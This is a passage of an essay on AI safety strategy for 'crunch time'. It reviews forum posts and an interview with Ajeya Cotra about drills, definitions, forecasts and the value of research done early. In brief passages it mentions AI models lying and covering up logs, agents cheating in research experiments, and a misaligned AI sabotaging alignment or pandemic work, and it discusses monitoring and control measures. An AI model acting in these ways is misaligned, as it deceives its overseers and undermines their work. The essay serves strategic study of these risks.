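The evidence that practice helps is mostly people's impressions. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, another AI strategy game, drew lessons from 43 sessions over four years, but left evaluating its effect on players to later work. One person who played both the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours, and a 90-minute alternative thought they had perhaps learned about as much from the short one. A research group could test its own drills by giving them to half its members and later surprising everyone with a different mock emergency.

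### Rehearsing one conversation

Kokotajlo's *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects* (2020), published a year before Tyre's post, describes a more specific event to rehearse. An AI project has to choose between deploying or enlarging a powerful system and holding back to study its risks. Most people in the room know too little about those risks. Someone says that the usual worries don't apply to the new design, or that an improvised safety measure has dealt with them.

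Kokotajlo guessed that a month's delay at that point would add 10% to the total amount of safety and policy work, weighted by quality. He wanted to find people who might be in the room and prepare them with coaching and role-play, as students prepare for a thesis defence with a mock one. He intended his official lists of safety problems and strategies for this conversation, so that a worried employee wouldn't have to build the whole argument under pressure.

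One commenter objected that this decides the conclusion in advance, and asked why anyone should assume a new design is dangerous if the arguments for danger don't apply to it. The commenter added that the people who built the system might understand it better than their critics, and that delay could let a less careful competitor catch up. Kokotajlo conceded that delay would not always be right, but replied that new designs had often turned out to be risky for reasons nobody had thought of at first. For example, people once expected an AI that only answers questions to be safe, but later found several ways it could go wrong.

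If new designs tend to fail in new ways, as that reply suggests, a team could have a good answer to every item on the lists and still have an unsafe system. The lists would help a critic most when the team has overlooked a familiar problem. Role-play should include cases where the team is right and the critic should back down, or it will only train people to win arguments.

### Teams and organisations

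The commenter TsviBT speculated that many groups of two to four people could get much more done together if they had the right preconditions, such as trust, goals they all know they share, and practice in understanding one another. A group would need to establish these before crunch time. TsviBT bases the idea on what the comment calls personal glimpses, but starting early is sensible. An organisation can hire an assistant at short notice, but colleagues need time to learn whose judgement to trust, because they learn it by seeing one another be right and wrong. Close teams can become echo chambers, so they need outsiders who will challenge them.

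Vanilla_cabs suggested a reserve of people whose time is better spent on other work for now, but who would switch to alignment when someone gives the signal. Another commenter, fT3g0, imagined setting up the final effort like a company, with most people in one office and a proven management structure. fT3g0 expected money to be plentiful by then and people from neighbouring fields to join, as BioNTech moved from cancer research to a Covid-19 vaccine.

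BioNTech could switch quickly because it had already spent years on the technology its vaccine used, and a reserve needs similar preparation. Machine learning engineers who had practised on alignment problems might be useful, while a list of willing volunteers would mostly give busy researchers more people to train. People in the single office may lack the access that Tyre's whole plan depends on, unless the office belongs to a company that is building AGI. fT3g0 also hoped that colleagues would motivate one another to work longer, which is the temptation Tyre warned about.

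John Wentworth was more interested in how an organisation becomes good at solving problems it has never seen. He suggested continually giving it new and varied problems. Companies in volatile markets get this practice automatically, as do traders whose rivals keep changing tactics. An organisation without such rivals can use a red team, a group whose job is to attack its plans.

Wentworth's examples don't prove that variety makes companies more adaptable, because companies that were bad at adapting may have gone out of business. Still, if he is right, a lab that rehearses the same emergency every year will mainly get better at handling that emergency. It would do better to let a red team choose the next one and keep it secret until the morning of the drill.

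## Will there be a recognisable final period, and should work be left for it?

### Who declares it

Vanilla_cabs's reserve would need someone to signal that crunch time had started. Chris Leong, another commenter on Tyre's post, asked who would declare it and what signs they would go by. Tyre defines crunch time as the last few years before AGI, so nobody can be sure it has started until AGI is here. *Slowing AI* has the same problem, because it places crunch time shortly before companies deploy "critical models".

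In September 2022, Kokotajlo proposed a definition of crunch time that people can use without knowing the date. He defined it as the time when "it's relatively more important to optimize for direct effects rather than P2B". P2B stands for "Plan to P2B Better", a term from the essay *P₂B*, and covers anything that improves one's later plans, such as learning, saving money or recruiting allies. By this definition, a researcher is in crunch time when a month spent aligning an actual system is worth more than a month spent getting better at alignment. Kokotajlo proposed this as a replacement for his earlier idea, from *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, that people should plan around the point at which they lose the ability to change the outcome, which may come well before any visible takeover.

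Most of Tyre's proposals are P2B, so by this definition crunch time is when people should mostly stop doing them. Crunch time may also start at different times for different people. An engineer about to train a frontier model may be in it while a first-year student is not.

In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, rosehadshar (2023) defines the term and asks whether such a period will exist at all. The definition starts from all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out, which fall at different times and vary in how much they matter and how easy they are to influence. Crunch time is a period in which the important, influenceable decisions cluster. But the most important decisions may already be in the past, or they may come in several separate clusters. People's influence might also decline gradually as AI takes over more of the world's work. And a cluster could be one person's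 decision on one day or thousands of people's decisions over five years, which call for very different preparation.

People could also miss a real cluster, for instance because a lab keeps the crucial information private. Someone whose probability of being in crunch time jumps from 5% to 65% has a fairly clear reason to act. But if every member of a reserve stayed near 48% for years, none would have such a clear reason, and the reserve might never assemble. In the comments, rosehadshar saw no consensus on the best indicators and thought a research team should look for them.

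*Timelines to what?*, a later essay with a similar picture of decisions spread over time, shows how this might affect a career. It uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put 15% of the total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Suppose someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Starting the job in 2027 covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance. Taking the degree first misses the first 15 points, but the other 45 count for 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better.

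The essay then argues that one person can achieve more if the important decisions come soon, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and techniques matter. It therefore gives the years before 2029 triple weight, which raises the job's score to 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, against 63 for the degree. The essay admits that these weights could be totally wrong, but the job scores higher with any weight above 1.2. On these figures, someone who thinks early work is just over 20% more valuable than later work should already choose direct effects over self-improvement, even though most of the important decisions are still years away.

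### A year in which AI does the research

Ajeya Cotra uses "crunch time" more specifically, for the period that begins when AI has taken over all or nearly all AI research at the leading company. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and released by 80,000 Hours the following February, she said that progress that would otherwise have taken ten to thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She thinks that, by default, there might be about twelve months between the start of crunch time and a superintelligence that nobody can control. Cotra was a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, when she recorded the interview, and has since joined METR.

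This period has a beginning that people could observe, at least from inside the company. To let everyone else see it coming, Cotra would like companies to report:

- the highest benchmark scores that any of their models has reached, every three months and not only when they release a product;
- the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed;
- the results of any internal trials of whether AI makes their staff faster;
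- how they divide human work and AI computing between safety and capabilities;
- their most worrying incidents, for example a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs.

The figure on code review is a good choice because research can go only as fast as people can read while they check everything. If the share of code that people don't review rises, the AI has probably become more capable, and the company is certainly trusting it more. Cotra expects benchmarks alone to convince nobody, because once models reach the top score, researchers write a harder test. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries noticeably faster than before, but she concedes that this comes very late.

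Companies have reasons to keep these figures private, since fast progress attracts imitators, slow progress puts off investors, and incidents are embarrassing. Cotra still prefers publication to confidential reports to a government agency, which might have too few technical staff to interpret the data quickly and couldn't convince everyone else. She imagines the alarm as a society-wide conversation, like the one about Covid, and thinks it would be powerful if a well-known sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind.

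Her answer to Leong, then, is that no single person declares crunch time. But if the window lasts a year, a public argument about whether it has opened could use up several months. Wiblin, the interviewer, also imagined a foundation dithering because it feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed this was plausible, and added that a grant at Open Philanthropy could go through as many as four layers of people. An organisation could save some of this time by deciding in advance how it will respond to each sign.

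### Has it started?

Some people think we are already in crunch time. The Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, reposted the interview in April 2026 as *It's Crunch Time*. Thane Ruthenis disagrees, writing in a short LessWrong post, "I don't think we're in the crunch time". Ruthenis argues that deep learning needs far more data than people do and tends to learn the shallowest abilities that fit the data. Ruthenis doesn't expect the current methods to kill everyone, even if AI takes over improving them. The AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is some evidence against the claim about shallow abilities, but it doesn't show how much data the model needed.

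Forecasts don't settle whether there will be a recognisable final period. *Timelines to what?* follows Greenblatt's view of AI progress and puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Cotra thought AI able to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

Under Tyre's definition, the answer also depends on what counts as AGI. If AGI has to beat every expert and Cotra is right about the date, final crunch time will probably start within the next few years. But Cotra has met investors and technologists who say we more or less have AGI already, and by their standard, final crunch time is over.

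The public evidence suggests that crunch time hasn't started by Cotra's definition. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran could find training methods without help, but people had chosen the problems and decided how to score the results. A company might be further along in private, and outsiders see few of the figures that would show it. By Kokotajlo's test, crunch time has probably started for people who can influence how a company trains its next model, since they have an actual system to work on and may not have the same access in three years.

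### Can basic research wait?

Yudkowsky objected to the premise of Tyre's post. He predicted that people who now put off basic research will later say it is too late to do it. Raemon replied that the post was about something else.

Raemon was right about the post, since Tyre asks how to equip the people who will do the late work and never advises anyone to abandon early research. But Yudkowsky's worry about how people use the premise was justified. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reports occasionally hearing that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and that most present work is therefore marginal.

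Cotra's interview also supports the second half of Yudkowsky's prediction. She says that with perhaps twelve months left, people should concentrate on very short-term work rather than work with long lead times. People following that advice would obviously drop a theory that needs five years.

AI might shorten the five years, but Cotra sees a limit when a problem needs several insights that each build on the one before. A hundred AIs can search for the first insight in parallel, but none can start on the second until one of them has found the first. More computing power shortens each search without removing any of the steps. Basic research is therefore riskier to postpone than work that divides easily into separate experiments.

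Donald Hobson made a different objection to the premise, saying that GPT-3 allowed no safety research that GPT-1 did not. If more capable models don't make new research possible, researchers gain nothing by waiting for them. His claim was defensible as a description of 2021, because researchers can often develop a method on a weak model, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019.

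This doesn't hold for later models. Chen and colleagues needed agents that could propose a training method, write the code and learn from the scores. Some of the agents also cheated, so the researchers could study misbehaviour in a realistic setting.

Nobody could have run those experiments with GPT-1, which could barely keep to a topic for a few paragraphs. The premise that some failures appear only in capable systems is right. But the agents ran on a model that Anthropic already had in 2026, so researchers can learn from capable systems before the final few months. If they keep up with each generation, they will know more about the final one.

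### Does human work add or multiply?

Even if some research can wait, people may be wrong to think that their present work is marginal. Gietelink Oldenziel distinguishes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AIs do it. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as supervisors, and what they get from the AIs depends on how well they can direct and judge the work.

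If the total R is the sum of the human contribution H and the AI contribution A, and A is 100, then raising H from 1 to 2 raises R from 101 to 102, or about 1%. If R = H × A, the same improvement doubles R from 100 to 200. Someone who believes the first equation may reasonably conclude that alignment research in 2026 hardly matters. If the second is right, anything that makes people better supervisors becomes more valuable as AI improves.

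One commenter's experience fits the multiplicative model. They get useful answers from a language model only when they ask about something they almost know already, because it usually gives several wrong answers first and they need to be able to spot them. They add that some competence values may be negative, so a researcher with bad judgement and a thousand AI assistants could do a lot of harm.

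Another commenter accepted that people would be a bottleneck but thought that expertise in a particular problem would not be one for long. The commenter expected it to matter more whether anyone could safely use the most powerful models at all, and so recommended research on ways to check and contain AI, such as monitoring its written reasoning or having AIs debate each other. In the same notation, if only a share s of the AI's potential work is safe to use, then R = H × s × A. Doubling s raises R as much as doubling H does, and it helps with everyone's problems at once.

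A sceptic in the same thread objected that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can tell when s has gone up. The commenter answered that a safety team could at least say whether it is as worried by one deployment plan as by another. That is enough to choose between plans. But it makes s depend on the team's judgement, and so partly on H, which means that expertise in the problem is harder to separate from methods of oversight than the reply suggests.

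The same thread contains a sensible way of sorting present work by how easily AI could speed it up later. The reply recommends three kinds of problem:

1. those that people must solve before they can safely use AI to speed up research, such as oversight;
2. those that AI will not speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions;
3. those that a few years of human effort could turn into problems AI can speed up.

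Its example of the third is the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good example from outside alignment. An AI system could prove it only because someone had already worked out a precise statement of it.

How much judgement matters depends on whether AI can supply it too. In the October 2025 interview, Cotra said AI was much better at helping her friends who do machine learning research than at helping her with grant decisions and more speculative thinking. She expects AI to be best at tasks where people can recognise success quickly, because developers can train it on a clear signal, such as whether code runs.

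Her comparison is one person's impression, and models have improved a lot since then. But the reason she gives still applies to research, where people may not know for years whether a question was worth asking. When a program can score the result, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents already beat human ideas, and the additive model may be close to the truth. The multiplicative model seems the better guess for the work of deciding which questions to ask.

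### What to do first

Cotra recommends using the years before crunch time for work that inherently takes a long time, or that crunch-time AIs will be worst at compared with people now. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment takes years, and so does building agreement on an unfamiliar idea. If nobody has heard of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down and spend the time on safety, nobody will think of asking an AI to draft one. She also wants governments to start using AI, because otherwise, in her comparison, companies will have fast cars while their regulators have "horses and buggies".

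The rule is part of a plan to redirect most AI labour, once the window opens, from improving AI to alignment, defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, and better collective decisions. Cotra would much rather the transition took ten or twenty years than one, and thinks people should spend any time they gain on this work.

The plan only works if the window exists, people notice it, and it lasts at least about six months. If AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, there is no time to redirect anything. The AIs also have to be good at something besides AI research. Cotra imagines narrow systems that can only make the next model learn faster, until they find a design that is both general and dangerous.

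People must also be able to get honest work out of AIs they don't yet trust. A misaligned AI would have reason to do alignment research badly, and just as much reason to sabotage a project on pandemics if it might later want to threaten people with a disease. Cotra is fairly optimistic about controlling early systems. If that failed, she would hope for a slowdown, but people would then have to do the safety work without AI's help.

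Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies don't carry it out. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign 100 of them to safety. Wiblin notes in his summary of the interview that no company has committed to a specific share. Cotra would like companies to raise the share gradually, since a large company under pressure from competitors is unlikely to change direction all at once.

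Cotra's list shares little with Tyre's except the advice to adopt new AI tools quickly. Tyre pictured a few hundred people doing the critical research and asked how to keep them rested, skilled and brave. Cotra expects AIs to do most of the research, while people decide what the AIs work on and how far to trust them. By her rule, Tyre's advice to build courage and good working habits still makes sense, because these take months or years to develop and an AI can't supply them when they're needed. Learning another field in advance is less urgent if an AI can explain it, though people still need to know enough to catch its mistakes.

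Cotra also says more about how outsiders could get access to the models, which Tyre had made a condition of the whole project. In crunch time an AI company might keep its best models to itself, or it might want the computing power for its own research and so charge more than a charity can pay. She suggests that a foundation could own chips and rent them out until it needs them, or hold shares that would rise with the price of computing, such as Nvidia's. Either would help with the cost, but a foundation with its own chips would still need a deal with an AI company to run the newest models on them.
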